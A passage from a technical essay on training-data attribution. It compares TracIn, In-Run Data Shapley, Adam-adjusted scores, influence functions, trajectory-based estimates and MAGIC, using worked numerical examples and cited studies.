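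Using a formula meant for a different optimizer can badly distort the accounts. In *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that, for models trained with Adam, contribution scores that assumed plain stochastic gradient descent had a correlation of only about 0.11 with the true contributions, while scores adapted to Adam had a correlation above 0.99. The wrong formula would divide the profit incorrectly among the examples, but the total would still be correct because it comes from the loss before and after each step.

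Even for plain gradient descent, the small-step formula has an error that depends on curvature. With the loss ½θ² and a learning rate of 0.1, one step takes θ from 1 to 0.9, but the smooth path reaches only 0.9048 in the same time. In Guo, He and Morel (2026), *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning*, the smooth path is replaced by

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla L - \frac{\eta}{2}\nabla^2 L\,\nabla L,$$

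where ∇²*L* is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. In the example, this path reaches 0.9003. The extra term adds a correction to every example's order, and since *L* is the average loss over the whole training set, each correction depends on all the other examples too. Random batches add another term, which depends on the curvature of the model's output and on how much the gradient varies from batch to batch.

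### What does not carry over

The identity makes the bookkeeping exact, but training examples still aren't traders, because they don't choose what to buy. An example's order follows from its gradient and the optimiser, and the shuffling of the data determines when it goes through. The order may look like a sensible bet on a known label for the example's own input, but its effect on other inputs is a side effect. If a photograph of a wolf has a large tangent kernel with a photograph of a husky, its order may also buy "wolf" shares on the husky photograph, whatever that photograph's correct label is.

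Softmax never gives a label a probability of exactly 1, so the error $t_i - p_i$ never reaches zero. An example in the batch therefore trades wherever the kernel passes on its error, and only the people running the training can keep it out of the market.

Examples also have no wealth in gradient descent, where the size of an order depends instead on the current error. For a given kernel, the largest orders come from the examples that the model fits worst. This helps the model learn difficult cases, but it also gives a mislabelled example a large order every time it appears, until the model has memorised the wrong label. In the market that Barbu and Lay built from training examples, by contrast, each example has a budget and loses influence when it bets wrongly. If the budgets' learning rate is 0.1, an example with a similarity of 0.8 to a new input loses 8 per cent of its budget by betting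 on the wrong label there.

The regret bounds do not apply either, because they require a loss that is convex in the parameters, and a neural network's loss is not. The limit on the market maker's loss, from which Chen and Vaughan derived their bound, still holds for each evaluation example, but here it caps only how far the loss on that example can fall. The accounts may record a profit at every step even if training never reaches a much better set of parameters.

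The guarantees hold again if the logits are linear in the parameters being trained, because cross-entropy is convex in the logits, and a convex function of a linear function is convex. The logits are exactly linear in those parameters if someone trains only the last layer of a network. They are also linear in the limit of infinitely wide networks, given suitable initial weights and learning rates. In that limit the parameters move so little that the network behaves like its linear approximation at the start of training, and the tangent kernel stays fixed.

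In these cases, the standard analysis of online gradient descent applies. Suppose training takes one example at a time and records the loss on each before updating. Over *T* examples, the regret against any rival parameter vector is at most

$$\frac{D^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta G^2 T}{2},$$

where *D* is the rival's distance from the initial parameters and *G* is the greatest length of any gradient. The best learning rate reduces this to $DG\sqrt{T}$. With *D* = 10, *G* = 1 and 10,000 examples, the bound is 1,000, or 0.1 per example.

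The comparison is seriously restricted because it covers only rivals within the same linear family. Ordinary networks have finite width, and their tangent kernels change during training as they learn new features. Guo and colleagues cite evidence that the best networks perform substantially better than models with fixed kernels. Linearising a network therefore restores the guarantee by removing some of the learning that makes it useful.

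## Dividing a step's profit among the examples in a batch

When a training step uses only one example, there is nothing to divide. The step's trade earns the fall in the evaluation loss, and that example gets all of it. Write $\ell_e$ for the loss on the evaluation example and $i_t$ for the training example in step *t*. Over the whole run, example *i* earns

$$\sum_{t:\,i_t=i}\left[\ell_e(\theta_t)-\ell_e(\theta_{t+1})\right].$$

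*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) proposed this sum as the ideal form of a score called TracIn. Each step uses exactly one example, so the scores add up to the total fall in loss. Examples with positive scores are called "proponents" of the model's prediction, and those with negative scores are called "opponents".

In practice, each training update usually comes from a batch of several examples. Suppose a model has one parameter θ, starting at 0, and the evaluation loss is ½(1 − θ)². Example A pushes θ up by 0.6 and example B pushes it up by 0.2. Together they take θ to 0.8 and reduce the loss from 0.5 to 0.02, a profit of 0.48. Applied alone, A would produce a profit of 0.42 and B 0.18, which add up to 0.12 more than the actual profit. Applying A first and then B would give A 0.42 and B 0.06, while the reverse order would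 give A 0.30 and B 0.18. Both orders account for the full 0.48, but the two examples were applied at the same time, so neither order describes what happened. Garima and colleagues saw no obvious way to redistribute a batch's profit exactly, so they used an approximation.

### The first-order split

A small update changes the evaluation loss by roughly the dot product of the update and the loss's gradient. Under gradient descent, the update is a sum with one term for each example in the batch, so the dot product splits the same way. Example *i* earns

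$$\eta\,\nabla\ell_e(\theta_t)\cdot\nabla\ell_i(\theta_t),$$

where η includes any division by the batch size. The profit is positive if a step that lowers the loss on the training example would also lower it on the evaluation example.

By the chain rule, this formula equals what example *i*'s order on the evaluation input would earn if the whole order went through at the opening prices. Garima and colleagues do not use these market terms. In the earlier linear classifier, the order that earned 0.30 would have earned 0.33 at those prices. The formula leaves out the charge for moving prices, which depends on all the orders in the batch, and any curvature in how the logits respond to the parameters.

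For A and B, the formula gives 0.6 and 0.2, a total of 0.8, which is well above the true total of 0.48. If both pushes were a tenth as large, it would give a total of 0.080, close to the true profit of 0.077. Garima and colleagues tested the approximation on a network with 240,000 parameters that classified handwritten digits. Over 100 test images, the correlation between the predicted and actual changes in loss at each step was 0.978. That is good evidence for the batch totals, but it cannot confirm the split, since many different splits have the same total.

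### Accounts from saved checkpoints

To use the first-order formula, researchers must either choose the evaluation example before training or replay the run. Garima and colleagues avoid this by using checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved at intervals during training. At each checkpoint, they multiply the learning rate by the dot product of the two gradients, then add up the results. The method assumes that, between checkpoints, each example appears exactly once and the learning rate stays constant. It also replaces the gradients at the moment of training with gradients from the next checkpoint.

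The approximate scores can still help find mislabelled images. Garima and colleagues gave wrong labels to 10 per cent of the images in CIFAR-10 and ranked all the images by their profit on themselves. Mislabelled images tend to rank high because their large orders lower the loss on their own wrong labels. The top fifth of the ranking contained more than 80 per cent of the mislabelled images, compared with less than half for two rival methods.

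Another model sorted encyclopedia entries into categories, and an article about the Spanish president Manuel Azaña belonged under "office-holder". One of the training examples that counted most strongly against that classification was an article about a boy-band singer who was also a politician, labeled "artist". The label was defensible, but the example linked political words to artists.

For accounting purposes, the main weakness is that the scores depend on the choice of checkpoints. On CIFAR-10, scores from the 30th checkpoint placed more mislabelled deer and frogs near the top, while scores from the 150th placed more mislabelled trucks there. Checkpoints after the model has converged add little because the gradients are tiny. The method can also score an example that was never in the training set, by estimating what it would have done at each checkpoint. Garima and colleagues consider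 this a valid use, but in a market account it would record a profit for an example that never took part in a trade.

To save memory, researchers often restrict the calculation to the network's last layer. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that examples can have large, opposing effects in that layer, and that the choice of layer can distort the scores. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) describes a system that still uses this shortcut, relying on three checkpoints and the final layer.

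### The Shapley value

A fairer rule is to average each example's profit over the orders in which A and B could have moved. A earns 0.42 if it moves first and 0.30 if it moves second, so its average is 0.36. B's average is 0.12, and the two add up to 0.48. These averages are Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for cooperative games.

With *n* players, let *U*(*S*) be the payoff that a group *S* would achieve on its own. Player *i*'s Shapley value is

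$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{S\not\ni i}\binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\left[U(S\cup\{i\})-U(S)\right].$$

The sum runs over every group that excludes *i*, and the weights make each possible order count equally. No other rule satisfies all four of these axioms:

- Null player: a player who never changes the payoff receives nothing.
- Symmetry: two players who always make the same difference receive the same amount.
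- Linearity: if a game's payoff is the sum of two other payoffs, each player's value is the sum of their values in those two games.
- Efficiency: the values add up to the payoff of the whole group.

Efficiency ensures that the examples' shares add up to the total payoff, and linearity lets us add those shares across steps and evaluation examples. But the axioms do not determine which payoff to divide. In the usual application to data, *U*(*S*) is the performance of a model trained from scratch on the subset *S*, so an exact calculation requires a training run for every subset.

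### Shapley values within one run

Wang and colleagues instead treat each training step as a separate game among the examples in its batch, a method they call In-Run Data Shapley. A subset's payoff is the fall in evaluation loss if only that subset had contributed to the step:

$$U_t(S)=\ell_e(\theta_t)-\ell_e\Big(\theta_t-\eta\sum_{i\in S}\nabla\ell_i(\theta_t)\Big).$$

Their paper subtracts in the opposite order, so helpful data have negative scores in its formulas. An example's value for the run is the sum of its values over all steps.

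Each game starts from the parameters the actual run had reached. If the calculation leaves an example out of step 100, step 101 still starts from the parameters the full batch produced. The values therefore describe one particular run, and the method does not estimate how training would have continued without the example.

A batch of 16 has 65,536 subsets, so Wang and colleagues approximate the payoff. In the first-order approximation, each example adds the same amount regardless of which others are present. Its Shapley value is therefore that amount, η∇ℓₑ·∇ℓᵢ, which is the TracIn formula. This links TracIn to the fairness axioms only weakly, because when contributions add up, every order of adding the examples produces the same split.

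The axioms have more to do at second order, where the effects of the examples interact. Let *H* be the matrix of second derivatives of the evaluation loss. Example *i* then earns

$$\eta\,\nabla\ell_e\cdot\nabla\ell_i-\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\nabla\ell_i^{\top}H\sum_{j}\nabla\ell_j,$$

where the sum covers the whole batch, including *i*. Curvature creates an interaction between each pair of examples, and the Shapley value gives half of it to each. For A and B, the formula gives exactly 0.36 and 0.12, because the loss in that example is quadratic.

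The second-order formula also partly solves the problem of counting duplicates. If the batch consisted of two copies of A, the first-order formula would credit each copy with 0.6. The second-order formula would give each 0.24, which adds up to the true profit of 0.48. Three examples that each push θ up by 0.8 would overshoot so far that each would lose 0.16, although any one alone would have earned 0.48. However, the interaction term covers only copies in the same batch. A copy in a later batch earns less only if the model has already learned from the first one.

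Computing these dot products directly would mean storing a full gradient for every example. Wang and colleagues avoid this by using the structure of a network's layers. In a linear layer, let *a* be an example's vector of inputs and *b* the gradient of its loss with respect to the layer's outputs. The gradient for the layer's weights is the outer product of *a* and *b*, a table of every entry of *a* times every entry of *b*. For two examples,

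$$(a_1\otimes b_1)\cdot(a_2\otimes b_2)=(a_1\cdot a_2)(b_1\cdot b_2).$$

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, but computing the right-hand side takes only two dot products between vectors of length 1,000. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients, already produces all four vectors if the evaluation example passes through the network with the batch. For text, the calculation must also compare every position in one passage with every position in the other. In tests on one GPU, first-order scores added almost nothing to training time, and second-order scores roughly doubled it. Both were more than 30 times faster than computing each example's gradient separately.

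The evaluation data must be available before training starts. If they arrive later, Wang and colleagues suggest using saved checkpoints, which brings back the weaknesses of that method.

### The accounts of a GPT-2 run

Wang and colleagues tested their method on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. They trained it on a version of the Pile, a large text collection that its makers had already filtered, with copyrighted material removed. To check the approximations, they drew random subsets of a batch and compared the predicted and actual changes in loss. After outliers were removed, first-order errors were generally below 10 per cent and second-order errors below 4 per cent.

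Those figures apply to ordinary gradient descent steps, which Wang and colleagues use to define the payoff. The GPT-2 run used AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, and clipped large gradients. The scores therefore describe steps that training did not take, and they may not add up to the actual fall in loss.

Even so, they identified some clearly bad data. In a 20,000-step run, about 16 per cent of the texts had negative second-order values when measured on the Pile's validation set. Some of these texts contained only blank space, meaningless numbers or stray symbols. Wang and colleagues removed all the texts with negative values and trained a new model on the rest. It reached a test loss of 3.75 in about 25 per cent fewer steps than the original run.

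The retraining result supports the negative scores as a group, but the score of any one text is weaker evidence. With batches of 16, 20,000 steps use 320,000 texts, a small fraction of the roughly 10 billion tokens available, so most of those texts probably appeared in only one batch. Some texts with negative scores also looked normal, and Wang and colleagues suspect that these merely differed from the validation data.

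A text's profit also depended on when it appeared in training. In a separate analysis that used a mathematical text as the evaluation example, arXiv papers, many of them on mathematics and physics, accounted for a much larger share of the profit than of the training data. General web pages were profitable in the first few steps, but their contribution soon turned negative and eventually settled near zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that general text first teaches grammar and common knowledge, which a model needs for any task, and that more relevant text matters later. The pattern fits that explanation, although they did not test it separately. Average profits also shrank as training progressed, so a late text could have a small profit simply because the model had less left to learn.

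The scores also reflected similarities in meaning. When the evaluation text was a close paraphrase of a training text, the original ranked first among about 320,000 texts. When the evaluation text was a heavier rewrite, the original ranked about 32nd on average. This test used only three groups of texts.

### How much Adam changes the values

Ding and colleagues adapted the method to Adam, which divides a running average of past gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. Their paper reports several correlations that measure different things.

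| What Ding and colleagues compared | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|
| Retraining-based Shapley values under gradient descent and under Adam | 0.06 |
| Scores from separate gradient descent and Adam runs | 0.11 |
| The gradient descent formula and the measured effect of an Adam step | 0.74 or 0.84 |
| The Adam formula and the measured effect of an Adam step | above 0.99 |
| A faster version of the Adam formula and the full version | 0.98 overall, 0.75 in the first ten steps |

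The abstract presents the earlier figure of 0.11 as a correlation with true contributions, but the experimental section describes a comparison between two independent training runs that differ in both formula and training path, so this figure needs the most care. The correlations of 0.74 and 0.84 are more direct evidence, and they suggest that the gradient descent formula is a fair guide to a single Adam step. The formula's accuracy varied with the learning rate, which may explain why the paper gives two figures.

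The correlation of 0.06 suggests that a data point's value depends on the optimiser. However, retraining-based values are noisy, and Ding and colleagues do not report how well two sets of values from the same optimiser would agree. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from Adam.

In their own paraphrase test, the gradient descent method did much worse than Wang and colleagues had found. Among about 1,000 training texts, it ranked the source of a paraphrase 150th on average, while the Adam version ranked it about seventh. The two tests used different models and datasets, so it is unclear how far the earlier success would carry over. *OptiSelect* (2026) describes other work in which scores without Adam's rescaling favoured long texts with large gradients over truly influential ones.

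Correcting for Adam can slow training only slightly. The faster version processed 88 texts a second, compared with 92 for ordinary training, and used almost no extra memory. The correction depends on Adam's running averages at the step when the example was used, so saved parameters alone are not enough to compute it. *dattri-LLM* (2026), which describes a software library for data attribution, therefore computes it during training.

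### Momentum and authorship

Adam also makes it harder to decide which examples were responsible for an update. Its momentum, a running average of gradients, typically keeps 90 per cent of its old value at each step and takes 10 per cent from the new batch, so the latest seven batches together supply just over half the weight in the average. If every gradient in a batch were zero, momentum from earlier batches would still move the parameters, and the evaluation loss might fall without that batch having contributed to the profit.

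Ding and colleagues' formula does not solve this problem. Each example's score is the sum of a term for its own gradient and a term for the accumulated momentum, which is the same for every example in the batch. A Shapley value should leave out the momentum term, because the momentum would have moved the parameters whether or not the example was present. In a batch of 16, adding up the scores counts that movement 16 times. The high correlation can't rule out this error, because adding the same amount to every score in a batch doesn't change the correlation within that batch.

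A better split follows from the definition of Adam, although neither paper uses it. Let β be the fraction of the old average that Adam keeps, and let *v* be the running average of squared gradients. Ignoring Adam's correction for its first few steps, an example from *k* steps ago earns

$$(1-\beta)\beta^k\,\eta\,\nabla\ell_e(\theta_t)\cdot\frac{\nabla\ell_i(\theta_{t-k})}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon}$$

in step *t*, where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. To first order, these amounts add up to the fall in loss, apart from the effect of weight decay, which needs an account of its own because no example causes it. The split takes *v* as given, however. An example with a large gradient also raises *v* and so shrinks the steps that other examples cause, an effect that does not appear in anyone's account.

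*Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW* (Liu and Li, 2026) examines these delayed effects by comparing two runs that differ only in one batch's gradient. In a simplified version of the paper's model, a change that exists only in the momentum has no effect on the parameters at first. If its effects persist and do not alter later gradients, the change in the parameters is 1.9 times as large after the second step as after the first, and 2.7 times as large after the third. The optimiser's memory can also affect whether the changed gradient eventually raises or lowers the loss, so a batch's profit in the step when it appears may be a poor guide to its later effect.

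In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how the final model would change if one example had been missing from one step, following both of AdamW's running averages through the rest of training. For GPT-2 at a learning rate of 0.0001, the rank correlation between predicted and true effects rose from 0.37 with a formula for gradient descent to 0.73 with one for AdamW. For a small image classifier at a higher learning rate, it rose only from 0.02 to 0.09. Matching the formula to the optimiser helps, but the approximation can still fail when the steps are large.

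### Benefit given and benefit received

So far the evaluation example has been used only to measure other examples' profits, but it may belong to someone who also supplied training data. Sundararajan and Krichene (2022), in *Reciprocity in Machine Learning*, ask whether such people get as much from a model as they give. A person's outflow is the profit their training data earn on other people's evaluation examples, and their inflow is the profit other people's training data earn on that person's evaluation examples.

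Sundararajan and Krichene prove that, with TracIn scores and stochastic gradient descent, every person's expected inflow equals their expected outflow. The proof assumes that training and evaluation examples are drawn independently from the same distribution and that each batch is independent of the earlier ones. It does not require a convex loss. At any given parameters, your example is as likely to be in the batch while mine is in the evaluation set as the other way round. The profit is the same in both cases because a dot product is the same in either order. Adding this up over all steps and all other people gives the theorem.

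Examples recur during training, which breaks the independence assumption, but Sundararajan and Krichene tested the result on 100,000 film ratings from 943 people. The correlation between inflow and outflow was 0.89 for one random division of the data and 0.97 when they averaged over ten. After averaging, a quarter of people still had an inflow and outflow that differed by more than a factor of about two, and 11 per cent had a small negative outflow despite a positive inflow.

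Reciprocity can also fade if training continues too long. Sundararajan and Krichene extended training on a medical dataset from 200 steps to 1,000. The evaluation loss rose by only about 1 per cent, but inflow and outflow became much less balanced. They suggest that individual gradients remained large but nearly cancelled out, so the accounts recorded large profits and losses while the model hardly changed.

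Under the theorem, a training example profits by helping the evaluation example, whose owner loses nothing. In a market where traders bet against one another, by contrast, one trader's profit is another's loss. A negative profit means that the two examples conflict, and to first order, training on either would harm the other by the same amount.

Suppose 90 per cent of people have one taste in films and 10 per cent have another. A training example earns 1 on an evaluation example from its own group and −0.5 on one from the other group. On average, the majority's data earn 0.85 and the minority's data lose 0.35. The minority's evaluation examples also lose an average of 0.35 from each training example, so the people whose data look harmful are also the people the model serves worst. Removing their data would improve the average result but increase their own loss to 0.5 per training example.

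Clipping can break reciprocity because it changes the training gradient but not the evaluation gradient. Adam's rescaling is less of a problem if it depends only on earlier steps, because the same factors then apply whichever example the model trains on. Momentum breaks reciprocity because it combines a training gradient from one step with an evaluation gradient from a later one.

The assumption of identical sampling is also hard to satisfy. Someone who joins a film service late may benefit from other users' ratings without having contributed to the model, and someone whose writing helped train a language model may never use it.

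## Comparing profit with the effect of removing a data point

People who ask how much a data point mattered often want to know what would have happened without it. For example, a company that has to delete a customer's records needs to know how its model would change if the company retrained it without them. The removal value of a data point measures this change as the rise in the final model's evaluation loss after retraining without that point. Profit does not, because it measures how the loss changed when the model trained on the point, regardless of the training that followed.

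### Two copies of the same example

Suppose a model has one parameter θ, which starts at 0, and two identical training examples, A and B. The loss on each, and on the evaluation example, is ½(θ − 1)². Gradient descent takes one step on A and then one on B, with a learning rate of 0.5. The step on A moves θ to 0.5 and cuts the loss from 0.5 to 0.125. The step on B moves θ to 0.75 and cuts the loss to 0.031. A's profit is therefore four times B's, even though the examples are identical.

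Without A, training would take one step on B, and θ would end at 0.5. The final loss would be 0.125, which is 0.094 higher than with both examples. Leaving out B has the same effect. Each example contributes 0.375 if it comes first and 0.094 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.234.

| | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 0.375 | 0.094 | 0.469 |
| Removal value | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.188 |
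| Shapley value | 0.234 | 0.234 | 0.469 |

Profits add up to the whole fall in loss, and so do Shapley values. Removal values add up to much less, because one copy alone produces most of the fall that the two produce together. If training went on alternating between A and B until θ reached 1, both removal values would be zero, since either copy alone would bring θ to 1. The sum can also be too large. If a model can answer a question only after training on two documents that each contain half of the answer, removing either one loses the entire gain, so the removal values add up to twice the gain.

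The Shapley values in the table come from comparing separate training runs on neither example, only one, and both. Ghorbani and Zou proposed valuing real datasets this way in 2019 and called the method Data Shapley. Training on every subset of 20 examples would take more than a million runs. With one example per step, In-Run Data Shapley would reproduce the profits.

A's Shapley value is 0.234, but deleting A would raise the loss by only 0.094. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a software library for data attribution, states that Shapley values could in principle solve the attribution problem exactly. Given this difference, that is true only if the problem is how to divide credit, rather than how to predict the effect of deleting a data point.

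### Influence functions

Measuring every removal value directly takes one training run per data point. Influence functions, a technique from robust statistics, estimate them all from a single trained model. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) showed how to compute these functions for modern machine-learning models.

Let $R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell_i(\theta)$ be the average training loss and $\hat\theta$ the parameters that minimise it. Now give one example *z* a little extra weight ε. At the new minimum,

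$$\nabla R(\theta) + \epsilon\nabla\ell_z(\theta) = 0.$$

If ε is small, the new minimum is close to the old one, and a linear approximation to the gradient is good enough. The gradient of *R* is zero at $\hat\theta$, so the approximation leaves $H\Delta + \epsilon\nabla\ell_z(\hat\theta) = 0$, where Δ is the change in the parameters and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of *R*. The solution is

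$$\Delta = -\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla\ell_z(\hat\theta).$$

Removing an example corresponds to ε = −1/*n*. Multiplying by the gradient of the evaluation loss gives the estimated removal value of example *i*:

$$\frac{1}{n}\nabla\ell_e(\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta).$$

The first-order profit has the same two gradients but leaves out $H^{-1}$, which represents the pull of the rest of the data. Removing one example has little effect in directions of high curvature, where the other examples hold the parameters firmly, but can have a large effect in directions of low curvature.

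Koh and Liang show how much $H^{-1}$ matters with a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left it out, every training image of a 7 seemed to help with a test image of a 7, because pixel values are never negative and so neither are the dot products between images. When they included it, many of the 7s turned out to be harmful.

The estimates can also pick out rare data. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the 24 children from a dataset of 20,000 diabetic patients, then trained a model to predict hospital readmission. Three of the four remaining children had been readmitted, and the model misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these errors, each of the four was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

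### Why influences sum to zero

Adding up the estimates for all training examples gives

$$\sum_i\frac{1}{n}\nabla\ell_e^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i = \nabla\ell_e^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla R(\hat\theta) = 0.$$

For any evaluation example, the influences of all the training examples sum to zero. Koh and Liang do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from the condition that defines the minimum. Giving every training example the same extra weight multiplies the whole objective by a constant, which does not move the minimum. Influence therefore measures a training example relative to the rest of the data, whereas profits add up to the entire fall in loss.

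Suppose the training targets are 1, 2 and 6, and the loss on each is ½(θ − *y*)². The minimum is at the mean, θ = 3. For an evaluation example with a target of 2, the estimated removal values are 0.67, 0.33 and −1, which sum to zero. If training started at θ = 0, the evaluation loss fell from 2 to 0.5, so the profits sum to 1.5. The true removal values are 1.5, 0.63 and −0.38. The estimates have the right signs and order, but the true values do not sum to zero, because removing a third of the data is a large change.

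The zero sum also depends on having no separate regulariser. With a penalty on the parameters, the training gradients at the minimum balance the penalty's gradient instead of cancelling one another, so the influences usually do not sum to zero. Koh and Liang include any penalty in each example's loss. This restores the zero sum, but removing an example then also removes its share of the penalty.

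### What the formula estimates in a deep network

The derivation assumes that the parameters minimise the average loss and that this loss is strictly convex and twice differentiable. Logistic regression with a penalty satisfies these conditions, and for such a model Koh and Liang found that predicted and actual changes matched closely. For a small convolutional network that had not converged, the correlation between the two was 0.86 across the 100 most influential examples. However, they retrained the network from its final parameters instead of from scratch, which makes the test easier.

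In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) ran the harder test on five digit-classifying networks. For each network, they removed 20 random examples, one at a time, and retrained from the original starting point. The rank correlation between the influence estimates and the actual changes in test loss never exceeded 0.12. With only 20 removals per network, these correlations are imprecise, but they show no sign of a useful relationship.

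Bae and colleagues traced most of the mismatch to three differences between the formula and actual retraining. A deep network has many minima, so retraining from scratch may end at a different one. The formula also includes damping, a small multiple of the identity matrix added to *H* to make it invertible, which in effect penalises movement away from the finished parameters. Finally, training usually stops before reaching a minimum, so much of the change from further training would have happened whether or not the example was removed. Errors from the linear approximation and from computing $H^{-1}\nabla\ell$ inexactly were much smaller.

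They then identified what the formula does estimate. Starting from the finished parameters $\theta_s$, the proximal Bregman response function finds the θ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i D\big(f(\theta,x_i),f(\theta_s,x_i)\big) - \epsilon\,\ell_z(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_s\rVert^2,$$

where *f* is the network's output and *D* is a Bregman divergence. In words, the new model should do worse on example *z* but otherwise keep its predictions on the training data, and its parameters, close to what they were. The rank correlation with this quantity was 0.99 for a network with two hidden layers and 0.76 for a ResNet with 20 layers. The lowest of the five was 0.52.

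With cross-entropy, *D* equals the LMSR's charge for moving prices at input $x_i$, though Bae and colleagues do not make this connection. The formula therefore describes a trader who tries to undo one example's effect on the finished model and pays for every price change on the training inputs. Such an edit may well reveal which examples a model has memorised or which labels are wrong, but it is poor evidence of what a model would have learned without the example.

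In large language models, the size of *H* is also a problem. For GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, *H* has about 15 quadrillion entries. Grosse, Bae and colleagues scaled influence functions up to large language models in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), using an approximation called EK-FAC. EK-FAC treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's part of *H* from two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a trillion numbers with about two million.

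In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) examined whether the examples such methods select are relevant. They retrained GPT-2-type models on controlled splits of the data, using between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens, and tested three approximations on grammatical phenomena and factual knowledge. High-influence examples were relevant on average, but some did not directly contain the grammatical feature or fact in question.

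### Following one contribution through training

Instead of assuming that training reached a minimum, one can follow an example's effect through the steps that came after it. Suppose example *z* appears in step *s*, and we remove it from that step but keep every other example in its place. The final evaluation loss then rises by approximately

$$\eta_s\,\nabla\ell_e(\theta_T)^{\top}\left[\prod_{k=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_k H_k)\right]\nabla\ell_z(\theta_s),$$

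where $H_k$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the batch loss in step *k*. This is the unrolled formula for gradient descent. Each later step multiplies the original push by $I-\eta_k H_k$. In a direction with curvature *h*, the factor is 1 − η*h*, so the push survives if the curvature is zero, shrinks if it is moderately positive and grows if it is negative. A factor of 0.99 over 500 steps leaves less than 1 per cent of the push.

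For the two copies, A pushed θ up by 0.5 and B by 0.25. A's push also made B's gradient smaller, which cancelled half of A's effect on the final θ. Removing either copy would therefore lower the final θ by 0.25, so their removal values are equal. The formula gets this change in θ exactly right, but it estimates each removal value as 0.0625 instead of 0.094 because it ignores the curvature of the evaluation loss.

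Profit and the effect of removal agree on the last training step if that step uses a single example. No later step changes the effect, so removing the example undoes the fall in loss it produced.

The influence function is a limiting case of the same formula. Suppose training stays near a minimum, every step uses the whole dataset and the learning rate is small enough for the steps to settle. What survives of example *i*'s repeated pushes adds up to

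$$\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(I-\eta H)^k\,\nabla\ell_i = \frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i.$$

Large language models often see each text only once, so this limit describes their training poorly. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, point out that influence functions give two copies of a text the same score even if they appeared at different points in training. They instead estimate the effect of removing an example from a particular training step, and call this effect trajectory-specific leave-one-out. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step and stores a vector for each training example. The estimate is the dot product of this vector with an evaluation example's gradient.

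On a small digit classifier, the estimates had a high rank correlation with the results of actual retraining, while those from influence functions had a very weak one. The method also shows how later data can weaken the effect of similar earlier data. If many texts about quantum computing appear after an early one, the early text's effect on the final model fades, because the later texts cover much the same material.

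Wang and colleagues applied the method to Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters. Texts from a brief period at the start of training had a large effect on the final model. The effect then dropped for a long stretch and rose gradually towards the end. In the GPT-2 run used to test In-Run Data Shapley, average profits shrank as training went on. So a late text may have a small profit and still matter more to the final model than a text from the middle of the run. The comparison is rough, because the two models differ and the Pythia scores are divided by the learning rate.

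Data seen early and late in training has a large effect, so it may be enough to select data only in those stages. When Wang and colleagues selected data only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000, the model performed almost as well as when they selected data throughout training. However, their formula assumes plain gradient descent, even for models trained with Adam.

### Differentiating the whole run

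The most accurate estimates come from calculating the derivative exactly. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, give every training example a weight $w_i$, which is 1 if the example is present and 0 if it is absent. The final evaluation loss is then a function *F* of all the weights, and their prediction for any other set of weights is

$$F(w) \approx F(1,\ldots,1) + \sum_i\frac{\partial F}{\partial w_i}(w_i-1).$$

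Their algorithm finds the derivatives by going backwards through the training run one step at a time, much as backpropagation goes backwards through a network's layers. It reloads or recomputes the parameters at each step. It also accounts for the optimiser's running averages, so it works for Adam.

Ilyas and Engstrom fix the starting parameters and the order of the data, so that retraining on the same data always gives the same model. This lets them predict how removing data would change one specific model, whereas most earlier methods predict the average change over many random runs. They tested their method, MAGIC, by removing a random 1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images. Its predicted losses had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, the correlation was 0.97, and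 existing methods did no better than guessing.

Accuracy declined as they removed more data, up to 20 per cent of it. The two copies show why. The exact derivatives predict that removing A would raise the loss by 0.0625 and that removing both copies would raise it by 0.125. Removing both actually raises it by 0.469, because the second copy matters much more once the first has gone, and a linear prediction cannot account for that.

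The amount of computation required is a more serious limitation. Each evaluation example takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, so 1,000 examples would take the equivalent of several thousand training runs. EK-FAC is slower for a single evaluation example, but adding more examples hardly increases the computation it needs.

MAGIC also requires smooth training, meaning that a small change in the weights must not change the derivatives much. Many standard training procedures don't meet this condition. Ilyas and Engstrom found that training for a few hundred steps before starting the calculation often fixes the problem, but the data in those steps then get no score. In the Pythia run, the earliest texts were among those with the largest effect on the final model.

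### Checking scores by retraining

Any set of scores can be checked against actual retraining. The usual test is the linear datamodelling score, or LDS:

1. Choose many random subsets of the training data, all the same size.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its result on the evaluation example.
3. Predict each result by adding up the scores of the examples in the subset.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual results, and average it over many evaluation examples.

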